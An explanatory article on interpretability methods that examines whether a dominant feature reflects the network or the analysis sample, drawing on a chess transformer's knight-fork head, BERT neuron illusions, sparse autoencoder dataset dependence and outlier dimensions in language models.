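# When one feature dominates an interpretability analysis: telling the network's bias from the sample's

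## What does it mean for one feature to dominate an analysis, and what could explain it?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks work internally. Researchers record a network's internal activity, alter parts of it, and try to describe in human terms what each part computes. They often find that one part outweighs all the others. For example, one direction in the activity may account for most of the variation, or removing one component may damage the output far more than removing any other. This can happen because the network really depends on that part, or because the researchers picked inputs on which that part is unusually active and a wider choice of inputs would have given a different result.

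One example comes from David Litman's 2026 post announcing chessformer_lens, a software library for looking inside chess networks. Litman tested a network called Maia-3 on positions that contain a knight fork, a knight move that attacks two valuable pieces at once. Removing one component, head 5 of a certain layer, lowered the forking move's logit (the raw score the network gives a move) by 2.78, while removing any other head in that layer lowered it by at most 0.14. The figures are from his preview of a paper he had not yet published.

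Every position in the sample contained a fork, so the experiment could not show what head 5 does in positions without one. The twenty-to-one gap is therefore not enough to conclude that head 5 is where the network finds forks.

### The basic terms

In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained Maia-3 to predict the moves that people of a given skill level play in online games. It comes in three sizes, and Litman's fork experiments use the smallest, with 5 million parameters. The network takes the 64 squares of the board as input and outputs a logit for each of 4,352 possible moves. The logits are then converted into probabilities, usually with the softmax function. With softmax, a fall of 2.78 in one move's logit divides its odds against any other move by about 16, if the other move's logit stays the same. A fall of 0.14 divides them by about 1.15.

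To get from the board to the scores, Maia-3 computes intermediate numbers called activations, layer by layer. It is a transformer, the design also used in today's language models. Each layer contains several attention heads, components that carry information from one place in the input to another, which in Maia-3 means from square to square. The heads add their outputs to a running total that later layers take as input. Because the outputs are added together, a researcher can subtract one head's contribution, run the rest of the network, and see how the result changes. This is called ablation. Activation patching is a milder intervention, in which the researcher replaces part of the network's activity on one input with the same part's activity on another input.

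A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property of the input, such as whether a king is in check, from the network's activations. Probing doesn't involve intervening on the network.

An internal feature, in the broad sense, is any unit, channel, attention head or direction in the activations whose activity tracks some property of the input. Some writers, including Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, also require that this activity causally affect behaviour connected with that property. The broad sense is more useful for studying dominance, because whether a feature affects behaviour, and on which inputs, is often in dispute.

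### How researchers measure dominance

A feature dominates when it far exceeds the others on some stated measure. Four kinds of measure are common, and they measure different things.

- Share of variance. Activations differ from one input to the next, and this measure gives the fraction of the differences that lies along one direction. The direction with the largest share is the first principal component. A large share means that the feature takes up much of the activity. It does not follow that the output depends on it.
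- Top-activating examples. Researchers rank inputs by how strongly each one activates the feature, then look for what the highest-ranked inputs have in common. This describes the feature at its extremes, and only among the inputs in the ranking.
- Probe accuracy. This is how often a probe reads the property correctly off the activations. As Barez and colleagues point out, later layers may never use information that a probe can read.
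- Effect of ablation or patching. Here the researcher changes the feature and records how far the output moves. Of the four, only this measure tests whether the feature makes a difference to the output, and it is the one behind the 2.78.

Even the last measure depends on the inputs. Barez and colleagues write the effect of replacing a set of components *S* on a single input *x* as the drop in some score *M*, and then average:

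effect(*S*, *B*) = average over inputs *x* in *B* of [ *M*(normal run on *x*) − *M*(run on *x* with *S* replaced) ]

The definition includes the set of inputs *B*, so 2.78 depends on both head 5 and the collection of forks. A different collection may give a different number for the same network.

The survey also criticizes interpretability work for often reporting results on carefully selected examples or samples from a narrow distribution, without reporting failures or coverage. Even careful selection can cause problems. Litman deliberately restricted his sample so that he would have a clean tactic to study.

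### Two explanations for one number

The analysis sample is the set of inputs researchers run their study on, and the reference distribution is the population of inputs their claim is about. For Maia-3, a natural reference distribution is the positions that come up when people play online. Even a broad sample of those positions involves choices about what to include. The test set on which Monroe and colleagues scored the network has 884,049 positions, but it leaves out the first ten moves of every game and everything after a player's clock falls below 30 seconds.

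Model bias means that the network itself gives one feature more weight than the others, on inputs where the others could have counted. Sampling bias means that the feature looks dominant because the analysis sample differs from the reference distribution. (A measure can also favour a feature that barely affects the output, and skewed training data can put a real bias into the network.)

Ablating head 5 will hurt the forking move equally badly whether Maia-3 relies on the head throughout its play or almost only in knight forks. Testing more forks would not help tell these two explanations apart, because a larger sample reduces the random error around 2.78 but not the sample's bias.

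The two explanations predict different results on other positions. Suppose a researcher draws positions at random from ordinary games and ablates each head in turn. Under model bias, ablating head 5 should still reduce support for the network's preferred move far more than ablating its neighbours does. Under sampling bias, head 5's effect should shrink to the level of the other heads, or another head should have the largest effect. The effect over the reference distribution is a weighted average of the effects in each kind of position, with each kind weighted by how common it is. A fork-only sample gives knight forks a weight of 1 and everything else 0. If forks made up one position in a hundred and head 5 did nothing in the rest, its average effect would be about 0.03 logits.

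It is also hard to know what to call the feature. For *When does a chess transformer see a knight fork*, Litman (2026) searched thousands of public games for knight forks that someone had played. In each one, the knight attacked king and queen together, captured nothing, and could not be captured immediately. Several properties nearly always occur together in such positions: the move is a fork, it gives check, it is usually the best move on the board, and a knight makes it. A feature with a large ablation effect could represent any of these properties.

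Litman saw this and tried to separate the properties. In *Fork around and find out part 2* he recorded the layer at which each move's score first rose past a threshold. About 92% of forks crossed it at the attention stage that contains head 5, compared with about 18% of second-best moves, so that stage was not just where the network settles on good moves. When he deleted the enemy queen, leaving a check but no fork, about 70% still crossed there. The edited positions kept the knight move, though, which he named at the end of the post as the one strong confound remaining.

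The decisive tests are in Litman (2026), *Fork around and find out part 3*, which ablated head 5 again, this time on other kinds of move. A negative number in the table means the move loses score when the head is ablated, so the head had been supporting it. A positive number means the head had been suppressing the move.

| Move tested | Positions | Mean change in the move's logit without head 5 |
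|---|---|---|
| Knight forks king and queen | 100 | −2.78 |
| Pawn forks king and queen | 250 | +0.10 |
| Knight makes a hollow attack on a queen | 400 | +0.56 |
| Knight makes a hollow attack on a rook | 400 | +0.13 |
| Knight makes a hollow attack on a bishop | 400 | −0.01 |
| Knight makes a hollow attack on a pawn | 400 | −0.11 |
| Good knight move that creates a real threat | not stated | −0.67 |
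| Good quiet knight move | not stated | −0.30 |
| Bad knight move that creates a real threat | not stated | +0.27 |
| Bad quiet knight move | not stated | +0.78 |

A hollow attack is an attack on a target that is defended or not worth taking. A good move is the network's first choice, and a bad move ranks tenth or lower and has a probability of at most 2%.

The pawn forks are the strongest evidence against the original reading. The tactic is the same, but with a different piece the effect almost disappears. The pattern across the heads also changes, and no single head stands out as head 5 did on knight forks. So head 5 does not detect forks in general. It also affects ordinary knight moves, raising the scores of some and lowering the scores of others. Litman now calls the fork-only picture spurious and describes the head as an auditor of knight moves, whose most distinctive effect is to lower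 the scores of pointless ones.

That seems a better description, but part of the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. Litman sorted moves into good and bad by the network's own ranking, which head 5 helps produce. Any head with a sizeable effect on knight moves would tend to appear to support the moves ranked highest and suppress those ranked lowest, whatever it was computing. This problem has less effect on the contrast between quiet and threatening moves within the bad group, and none on the pawn forks.

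The comparison set matters as much as the original sample. Barez and colleagues propose a specificity score, which divides the size of a component's effect on the target behaviour by the sum of its effects on the target and on a set of control behaviours. Using the figures in the table, head 5 scores 0.97 on knight forks when pawn forks are the only control, which would suggest a highly specialised component. The same head scores 0.58 when the controls are the four classes of good and bad knight moves.

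A component that dominates in one network may not dominate in related networks. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) ablated every head in the 23-million-parameter version, which has 16 heads in each layer. Two heads in different layers together account for about 30% of the total effect on knight forks at the highest skill setting, but their effects are much smaller at low settings. He warns that the rules he used to select positions are "upstream of every figure and datum."

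### Existence claims and prevalence claims

None of this makes the 2.78 wrong. What it can support depends on the claim.

An existence claim is that the network does something on some inputs, while a prevalence claim is that this usually drives the network. "In some positions Maia-3's choice of a knight fork depends on head 5" is an existence claim, and the fork sample supports it well. In *Fork around and find out part 2*, ablating head 5 removed the fork from first place in 62 of 100 positions, while ablating any other head in the layer did so in at most 11. The average drop was 2.94 logits, close to the later figure. Filtering the inputs does no harm here, because a few clear instances are enough to show that something happens, however the researcher found them. If the behaviour is rare, filtering may even be the sensible way to look for it.

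"Head 5 usually decides Maia-3's moves" is a prevalence claim, and the same 100 positions are nearly useless as evidence for it. A prevalence claim needs a count over the reference distribution, either from a random sample or from separate results for each kind of input, combined with how common each kind is. The usual error bars don't account for this. The 62 out of 100 has a 95% interval of roughly 52 to 72%, but that interval applies only to forks of the kind Litman mined, and it would be the same if head 5 were inactive in every other position.

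People easily slip from one claim to the other because they often do it just by choosing a name. "Fork detector" implies that the head responds to forks whichever piece makes them, and that detecting forks is its main function. The sample of 100 positions had tested neither claim, although the label sounds like a modest description of what was seen there. The new label carries some of the same risk. *Fork around and find out part 3* concludes that head 5 predominantly suppresses pointless knight moves, which is a claim about prevalence. Its table gives the average effect in each class of move, but not how often each class occurs on a real board. Pointless knight moves are probably common among the legal moves in most positions, so the conclusion may well be right, but checking it requires those frequencies.

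## How can the choice of inputs make a feature look dominant?

Head 5 looked like a fork detector because every position in the sample contained a knight fork. The general problem is easiest to see in a network small enough to work out on paper. Suppose its output *y* depends on two features:

*y* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂

Here *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the activities of the two features on a given input, and *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the weights the network gives them. If the features vary independently of each other, the variance of the output is

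Var(*y*) = *w*₁²·Var(*x*₁) + *w*₂²·Var(*x*₂)

A feature's contribution is its squared weight, which the network determines, multiplied by its variance, which depends on the sample. A researcher who knows only the feature's share of the total cannot tell which of the two made it large.

A yes/no feature equals 1 when present and 0 when absent. If it is present in a fraction *p* of the inputs, its variance is *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest when *p* is one half. Suppose the network gives two such features, A and B, the same weight, but A is present in 50% of inputs and B in 2%. Their variances are 0.25 and 0.0196, so A accounts for about 93% of the variance in the output. B would need a weight about 3.6 times as large as A's to account for as much of the variance.

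Ablation also mixes the two factors. Setting a feature to zero changes the output by *w* times its activity, so for a yes/no feature the average change is *w* times *p*. The table compares the measures for different samples, with equal weights throughout.

| Inputs with A | Inputs with B | A's share of output variance | A's average ablation effect, relative to B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 1 times |
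| 50% | 10% | 74% | 5 times |
| 50% | 2% | 93% | 25 times |
| 100% | 2% | 0% | 50 times |

In the last row, A never varies. Its share of the variance is zero however large its weight, because a constant cannot explain why outputs differ. Its average ablation effect is at its maximum, because ablation now removes something from every input. Litman's sample consisted of knight forks, so the feature was likewise always present. That made ablation as likely as possible to show a large effect, while a variance analysis would have been unable to show that forks matter at all. The output can also fail to vary, as in a chess position with one legal move, where no feature can change the choice.

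In real networks, the weight of one feature often depends on the others, so the formula holds at best approximately, for small changes around a typical input. The sample therefore matters more, because it affects the measured weights as well as the variances.

### Features that occur together

If the features are not independent, the variance has a third term:

Var(*y*) = *w*₁²·Var(*x*₁) + *w*₂²·Var(*x*₂) + 2*w*₁*w*₂·Cov(*x*₁, *x*₂)

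The covariance, Cov, measures how much the two features rise and fall together. Its term depends on both features, and analyses differ in which feature they attribute it to.

If each feature is present in half the inputs and the two agree on 90% of them, their covariance is 0.2. With both weights equal to 1, the output's total variance is 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.40 = 0.90. Each feature's own term is 28% of that, and the shared term is 44%. But a researcher who measures how much of the variance the first feature can predict by itself will get 90%, which leaves 10% for the second. Starting with the second feature reverses the result, so whichever feature the researcher thinks of first will look dominant.

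A feature can even take credit for work it doesn't do. If a researcher fits the output using *x*₂ alone, the apparent weight is

*w*₂ + *w*₁·Cov(*x*₁, *x*₂) / Var(*x*₂)

If the network ignores the second feature in the same sample (*w*₂ = 0), that feature's apparent weight is still 0.8, compared with a true weight of 1 for the feature the network uses. Correlation can also make features the network uses look unimportant. If the weights are 1 and −1, the two features mostly cancel, and each alone predicts only a tenth of the small variance that remains.

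Only the 10% of inputs where the features disagree can separate them. Litman's pawn forks helped for this reason, since they kept the fork and removed the knight. Ablation avoids this problem in the two-feature network if the researcher can remove one feature without disturbing the other, but its results still depend on how often each feature is present.

### Keeping only the successes

Researchers often discard inputs on which the network gave the wrong answer, which is sensible if they want to explain how it gets the right one. Researchers testing a chess network for look-ahead filtered their puzzles this way. But the filter changes how common each feature is in the sample.

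Suppose a feature is active on 10% of inputs, and the network succeeds on 90% of those and 30% of the rest. Keeping only the inputs where the network succeeds triples the odds that the feature is active (0.9/0.3 = 3), from 1:9 to 3:9. The feature is then active on 25% of the sample, and its variance has roughly doubled, from 0.09 to 0.19, even though the network hasn't changed.

The filter can also create correlations. Suppose two independent features are each present in half the inputs, and the network succeeds whenever at least one is present. Removing the failures then removes every input that has neither feature. Among the remaining inputs, each feature is present in two thirds, and the correlation between them is −0.5. A researcher might conclude that the network has two alternative methods and chooses between them, even though the filter alone produced the correlation.

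### Reading only the strongest examples

Researchers who name a neuron after the inputs that activate it most are selecting inputs by the neuron's own activity. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known warning about this. BERT, a 2018 language model much smaller than today's, turns a sentence into a list of 768 numbers. The researchers treated each number as the activity of one neuron in the final layer.

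Researchers ran BERT on 624,712 sentences from four collections: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. The Quora sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly asked about the meaning of songs. Those from the question-answering passages began with dates and described historical events, and those from the novels described someone taking out an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Each of these three collections suggested a clear meaning for the neuron, but the meanings had nothing obvious in common.

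Neuron 221 was not unusual. Across the four collections, the average neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns. Two annotators looked for patterns in groups of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or random ones. Both found a pattern in 20 of 25 groups of top sentences for neurons, but in only 4 of 29 random groups. The researchers also ranked sentences along random directions in the activations, and both annotators found a pattern in 27 of 33 groups of top sentences for those directions. A clear pattern among the top examples is therefore poor evidence that a neuron is special, since random directions produce one about as often.

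Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes. The first is that each collection covers only a narrow part of the language. A simple classifier could identify which collection a sentence came from with high accuracy from BERT's activations alone. The second is that BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so sentences at the far end of any direction tend to be close together and resemble each other. The third is that people see patterns too readily. One annotator found 40 patterns in 25 directions, while another found 23 in 40.

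The illusion did not depend on a few odd sentences. The 1% of Quora sentences farthest from the others filled 48% of the top places, but the illusion persisted when the researchers removed them, and also when they removed the farthest 10%.

They still found that some directions in BERT seem to keep a meaning across all four collections. They divided each collection into five bands by a neuron's activity and checked whether the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily from band to band. This happened for 23 to 30% of neuron-word pairs in any single collection and for 1.9% in all four, far more than chance would produce if the collections were independent. The test could find these directions because it used the whole range of activity.

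Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, agree that the BERT result shows the importance of the dataset, but they believe it also arose because the researchers looked only at highly activating inputs. Top examples show how often the concept is present when the neuron is active, but not how often the concept is present when the neuron is inactive. For example, suppose a neuron responds only to pets, and the dataset has six images, two of dogs and one each of a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron's top three images all contain a pet, and therefore an animal, so "animal detector" fits them perfectly even though the neuron doesn't respond to the other three animals.

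To see which scoring methods catch this mistake, Oikarinen and colleagues took the correct concept for a neuron and made it too broad by adding its label to random inputs until twice as many inputs had it. A reliable score should fall. A score based only on the inputs that activate the neuron most fell for none of the neurons, while the correlation between the concept and the neuron's activity, measured on uniformly sampled inputs, fell for 99.9% of them. When the researchers measured the same correlation on 25 inputs from the top 0.2% and 25 random ones, a kind of mixture that earlier studies had used to save effort, it fell for only 60.3%. The formula was the same, so the choice of inputs accounts for the difference. They add that researchers can still oversample inputs that strongly activate the neuron if they correct for it in the calculation.

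The reply is right about top examples, but using the whole range of activity would not have been enough for BERT. If Quora contains few sentences like the ones about the Battle of Britain, a label based on songs could score well across all of Quora and still fail on Wikipedia. Using several datasets is not enough either. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) checked that the top examples for each neuron it studied came from at least two parts of the Pile, a large mixed collection of text. It acknowledged that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum in only one kind of text, and left weaker activations for future work.

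### One image classifier, two explanations

Image researchers often explain a network using pictures that people have labelled with concepts such as "chair" or "dog". The choice of pictures usually depends on which datasets have labels. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested how much this choice matters by explaining the same network with two different datasets. The network classifies photographs into 365 kinds of scene. One set of explanations used 19,733 images from ADE20k, and the other used 10,103 images from Pascal.

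They tried three methods, and the explanations changed under all of them.

- The first method predicts the network's answer from the labelled concepts. For cornfields, the most important concepts were field, plant, sky and streetlight with ADE20k, but tire, sky, dog, water and signboard with Pascal.
- The second gives each neuron the label of the concept that best matches its activity. Of 123 neurons, 60 received very different labels. One was a pool-table neuron according to ADE20k and a horse neuron according to Pascal.
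- The third finds a direction in the activations for each concept. For 32 concepts, the two directions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means they are at right angles.

Ramaswamy and colleagues found that a neuron's score for the label from the other dataset was usually below the threshold for counting as a match, so most of the 60 neurons do not appear to respond to two things each.

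They suspect that the datasets' contents cause the difference. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images, while chairs appear in 13.5% and 16.7%. If a network gave dogs and chairs equal weight and the two occurred independently, dogs would account for 47% of their combined contribution in Pascal and about 3% in ADE20k, according to the variance formula. This calculation doesn't prove that frequency caused the differences in the real network, because the datasets also differ in the kinds of dogs and chairs they show and in what surrounds them.

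The directions could have low similarity for reasons other than the choice of dataset. Many different directions can separate pictures with dogs from pictures without them, and even two samples from the same dataset would give somewhat different directions. Only disagreement beyond that baseline can be attributed to the choice of dataset.

### Sparse autoencoders and their training data

The missing baseline matters even more for sparse autoencoders, which researchers now use widely to find features in language models. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rebuild the first network's activations by adding together a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers treat each dictionary entry, called a latent, as a candidate feature. Because the dictionary is learned from activations on the chosen inputs, those inputs help determine which features there are to measure,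 even before anyone measures dominance.

The autoencoder is trained to reduce its total error over the training text. A latent for a rare feature reduces that total only slightly, even if the language model relies heavily on the feature whenever it occurs. Because the dictionary has a limited number of latents, they tend to represent common features.

A 2024 interim report on the Alignment Forum, *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, compared two autoencoders for the same small chat model, Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat. Both had 32,768 latents and were trained on 400 million tokens (words or pieces of words), one on web text and the other on chat conversations. On chat data, the chat autoencoder reproduced 81.2% of the variance in the activations and the web autoencoder 75.4%. On web text, the web autoencoder did better, reproducing 80.8% to the chat autoencoder's 74.2%.

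Those gaps are modest, but averages can hide a large difference in one feature. The researchers also tried to reconstruct the model's refusal direction, which is the average difference between its activations on harmful and harmless instructions. It took more than 32 latents from the web autoencoder to do this better than a single latent from the chat autoencoder. Someone with only the web autoencoder might have concluded that refusal was spread across many features. The researchers attribute the difference to harmful instructions being much rarer in web text than in chats. However, they trained only one autoencoder on each dataset, so they could not measure how much autoencoders trained on the same data would differ by chance.

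In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) varied only the random starting weights between runs. In one case, autoencoders with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features. If two autoencoders trained on different datasets also shared 30% of their features, the starting weights alone might explain the difference.

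In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) used this instability to compare datasets. They trained two autoencoders from different starting weights on each dataset and counted the latents that matched. For the language model Pythia 2.8B, 29% matched when the training text was the model's own output, and 13% when it was FLAN, a collection of instructions and answers unlike the model's training data. For the smaller Pythia 1.4B, the figures were 71% and 61%. Unfamiliar text seems to make the features less reproducible. But the model's own text had no advantage over ordinary web text. In all five of the other models they tested, fewer latents matched with the model's own text than with the Pile.

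Correlations in the data can also distort individual latents. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports experiments with artificial data in which the researchers chose the true features. When one feature was positively correlated with four others, the autoencoder mixed some of it into the latents for those four. When the correlation was negative, it mixed in a negative amount, and with no correlation there was no mixing. As in the two-feature network, correlation leads to one feature getting credit for another, but here it also alters the learned feature itself. Such a latent may not work well on other kinds of data. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* reports that features for whether a question is answerable carried over only inconsistently to kinds of question outside the original domain.

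The obvious remedy is a larger and more varied sample. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) tested size and variety separately in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*. They compared autoencoders trained on small random samples of activations with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one design on Gemma-2-2B, 2.2% of latents closely matched the reference after training on 5 million tokens, and 28.9% did after 50 million. Yet the autoencoders trained on small samples often reconstructed the activations almost as well as the reference, so good reconstruction does not guarantee stable features.

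Ghosh and colleagues replaced random sampling with a method that increases variety by repeatedly picking the activation farthest from those already chosen. At 5 million tokens, the average size of the selected activations was 29% above normal, whereas random sampling left it unchanged, so the varied sample represented the network's usual activity less faithfully. They then had a language model describe each latent and tested how well the description predicted the latent's activity on new text. The varied samples scored higher in 79% of comparisons, but they were worse for reconstruction.

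## Can a feature fill the representation without driving the output?

One feature can dominate even when the sample is balanced, because some measures overstate certain features regardless of the inputs. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) demonstrated this with small networks in which two features had the same role in the output but accounted for very different shares of the representation's variance.

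Each input was a list of 32 ones and zeros, and the network had to output two yes/no labels. The easy label was the value of one digit. The hard label was whether four other digits added up to an odd number. The remaining 27 digits were noise. Each label was "yes" for half the inputs, and the two were independent, so the sample favoured neither. After training, the network got both labels right on inputs it had not seen before.

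The researchers then examined the last hidden layer, whose activations feed directly into the two outputs. A layer's activations on an input are also called its representation of that input. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a later article about the same experiments, reports that the easy label explained over 50% of the variance in this layer and the hard label only about 5%.

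The hard label can still be correct every time because the output layer multiplies activations by weights. A tenfold difference in variance means that one signal is about 3.2 times as large as the other, and a weight 3.2 times as large on the smaller signal makes up for the difference.

An intervention supports this explanation. For each label, the researchers computed the average difference between the activations for "yes" and "no", then added or subtracted multiples of that difference. Pushing along the easy label's direction flipped the easy label on every test input and never changed the hard one. Pushing along the hard label's direction did the reverse, except when the push was extremely large. The hard label also flipped after smaller pushes than the easy label did.

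### Why the easy feature has more variance

Part of the reason is that the network learns the easy label first. Even before the network was trained, a classifier could read that label off the last hidden layer with at least 98% accuracy. The easy label's variance kept growing long after the network had mastered it, especially while the network was learning the hard label. To test the effect of order, Lampinen and colleagues trained some networks on the hard label alone until they had mastered it, then added the easy one. The gap narrowed, but the easy label still explained more variance.

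The other part is that a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways. A feature is linear if a weighted sum of the inputs determines it, as with the value of a single digit. Checking whether a sum is odd requires intermediate steps. With two digits, the answer is "yes" if exactly one is 1. A network could check that at least one is 1 and that they are not both 1. It could also look for "first but not second" and "second but not first", and accept either. Both methods give the same answers but produce different intermediate activations. These intermediate results may account for much of the variance, which a measure based only on the final label will miss.

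The researchers therefore measured how much variance the relevant digits could explain in any combination, by giving every possible pattern its own indicator (four digits have 16 patterns). The gap remained until they also trained the hard label first. It then disappeared, and in some cases the hard feature explained slightly more variance than the easy one. However, this measure favors the hard feature because it includes anything the network retains about those digits, whether or not the output depends on it.

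How common a feature is in training also seems to matter. In another experiment, networks learned two easy and two hard labels. One label of each kind appeared in 50% of inputs and the other in 10%. The rarer labels explained less variance, although the networks predicted all four correctly. Some of this difference may come from the analysis sample, because the test inputs had the same label frequencies as the training inputs. A yes/no label present in 10% of inputs has only 36% as much variance as one present in 50%, even if the network treats them identically. A test set with all four labels at 50% would separate the effect of training frequency from that of sample frequency.

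The skew doesn't always favour the easy feature. In ResNets, image networks with connections that skip layers, an object's shape explained more variance than its colour, even though the networks learned colour faster. Training the digit networks with Adam, a common optimisation algorithm, and dropout, which randomly switches off units, eventually produced a slight skew towards the hard feature. In transformers that output several labels in sequence, earlier labels tended to explain more variance. Researchers therefore can't correct for the skew with a standard adjustment for difficulty.

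### How the skew misleads common analyses

Researchers who use principal component analysis often plot only the first two components. In the digit networks, this plot shows two clusters that match the easy label exactly and no sign of the hard label. With only those two components, the network still got the easy label right every time, but its accuracy on the hard label was no better than chance. It needed at least four components to beat chance on the hard label. Adding more easy labels to the task pushed the hard label into later components.

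Comparisons between networks have the same problem. In representational similarity analysis, a researcher measures how far apart each pair of inputs is in one network's activations, does the same in another network, and correlates the two sets of distances. High-variance features contribute most to the distances, so a network trained on both labels looked much like one trained only on the easy label and very different from one trained only on the hard label. Some networks trained on the same hard tasks even looked less like each other than like networks trained on easier tasks. Using cosine similarity instead of distance gave broadly similar results.

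### Rogue and outlier dimensions in language models

In language models, a handful of individual coordinates can dominate. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, studied four models of the time, each with 768 coordinates, or dimensions, per layer. Cosine similarity is a sum with one term for each dimension:

cos(*u*, *v*) = Σᵢ *uᵢvᵢ* / (|*u*||*v*|)

In two layers of the model XLNet, a single dimension contributed more than 99% of the average similarity between randomly chosen tokens. Across the four models studied, one to five "rogue dimensions" dominated the later layers.

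They then set each dimension to zero and measured how much the model's predictions changed. In the final layers of XLNet and GPT-2, removing the dimensions that dominated similarity made almost no difference. The mismatch was smaller in BERT. To correct for the dominant dimensions, they rescaled every dimension to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before computing similarity, which changes the measurement but not the model's behaviour. In nearly every layer, the scores then agreed better with human judgements of word similarity.

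The results differ for more recent models. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) looked for last-layer dimensions with extreme values on at least half of 50,000 text passages. They found at most a few dozen per model, out of several thousand, and set them all to zero. The table shows how often each model predicted the next token correctly before and after.

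| Model | Outlier dimensions | Average size, in standard deviations above the mean | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pythia-12b | 36 | 9.8 | 43.0% | 34.3% |
| mistral-7b | 28 | 9.6 | 46.6% | 41.9% |
| llama-8b | 12 | 11.9 | 49.2% | 41.8% |
| olmo2-13b | 24 | 10.8 | 52.1% | 41.0% |
| qwen-14b | 38 | 8.8 | 49.9% | 32.2% |
| stable-12b | 23 | 9.2 | 49.4% | 30.2% |
| gemma-9b | 6 | 17.2 | 48.4% | 48.0% |
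| opt-13b | 4 | 29.1 | 42.7% | 42.5% |

Removing the same number of random dimensions never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points, so the outliers matter in six of the models. Yet the two models with the most extreme values lost almost no accuracy when their outliers were removed. This may be partly because they have the fewest outlier dimensions, but the size of a dimension's values alone was a poor guide to its importance.

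In five of the six models, the outliers raise the scores of frequent tokens. Without them, pythia-12b predicted 11,116 different tokens across the passages, up from 7,504. With only the outliers left, it predicted 195. The outliers act almost like a constant, so even where pythia-12b correctly predicts "States", they add about 5 logits to "the", which the other dimensions have to outweigh. Macocco and colleagues note that earlier researchers saw the opposite in BERT, which predicted frequent words more often without its extreme dimensions. Those researchers defined extreme dimensions differently, and BERT is a different kind of model, so the results may not conflict.

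### Is it a bias?

"Bias" is a debatable word for these differences in variance. The hard label requires a different computation, so it unsurprisingly produces different activations. The difference also has consequences, such as changing how large a push is needed to flip a label. Lampinen and colleagues raise this objection in the 2025 article and have some sympathy with it. They reply that the variance, whatever it is called, leads researchers to biased conclusions about what the network computes.

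The easy feature's extra variance does not seem to have affected the original network's answers. The network used each feature for one of its two outputs and got both right, so it had no model bias towards the easy one. The balanced inputs also rule out sampling bias, which leaves the measure as the source of the skew. But the extra variance can matter when another system uses the same activations. In the 2024 experiments, the researchers trained new classifiers on the networks' activations to predict a label that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the extra variance led the new classifiers to rely much more on the easy one, which is a model bias.

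Researchers disagree about whether extreme activations in language models are an accident of the architecture or do something useful. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) gave models with 160 and 290 million parameters a separate, protected channel for producing their answers. The models recreated the extreme values inside the new channel, which the paper interprets as evidence that the values have a function. In pythia-12b, most of the outliers appeared after about 3,000 training steps, and removing them soon began to reduce accuracy. But the model was already predicting frequent words too often at step 500, when it had only one outlier dimension. The later outliers may be useful to the trained model, but it didn't need them to favour frequent words.

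### Comparing variance with the effect of removal

The practical test is to compare two rankings of the features, one by their share of the variance and one by how much the output changes when each is removed. Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, expresses a direction's importance as its variance multiplied by the output's sensitivity to it, much like the squared-weight formula for two independent features.

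To find out whether the highest-variance directions matter to the output, a researcher has to remove them and keep the rest. Salfati did the reverse in the middle layers of GPT-2, keeping only the eight directions with the most variance, which held about 95% of the total. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 47 to 3,441. This shows that the discarded 5% of the variance matters, but not that the eight directions are unimportant.

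In *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, Quemy (2026) found that two directions carry 90% of the variance in the last layer of GPT-2, yet removing all variation along them did not worsen the model's predictions. Quemy also pushed the activations by equal amounts along different directions. The output probabilities moved by an average of 0.12 nats (a unit of difference between probability distributions) for the eight directions with the most variance, compared with 0.56 for eight random ones. The pattern did not hold in the last layer of a small Pythia model, where the variance was much more spread out and the directions with the most variance were roughly as useful for prediction as those chosen for their effect on the output.

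A low-variance direction can also be crucial to performance. *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026) describes a network trained to stop at a particular place along a track. Its sixth principal component explained only 4.1% of the variance, but holding it fixed cut performance by 93% on trials without a cue. The first two components also mattered, since changing them altered where the network stopped.

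The result can also depend on how the researcher removes a feature. In XLNet's final layer, the top rogue dimension had an average value of 180, while the other dimensions averaged about −0.08. Setting such a dimension to zero removes both its variation and a large constant that later computations may depend on. Quemy replaced the variation with the mean, which leaves the constant in place. Share of variance measures only the variation, so Quemy's method is the fairer comparison. Macocco and colleagues set dimensions to zero, so some of the lost accuracy in their experiments may come from removing the constant.

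Removing many directions at once can hurt performance even when the directions are chosen at random. *Refit the Probe* (2026) removed 256 of the 768 directions in layers of a small Pythia model, choosing ones that carried information about nested brackets. Performance on a bracket task fell by 92%, but removing 256 random directions also reduced it by 42%. In most of the paper's tests, across two tasks and two kinds of model, a probe could still recover some of the target information after the paper reached its limit on how many directions to remove. When a network stores information this redundantly, removing a single direction may have little effect even if the network relies on the information.

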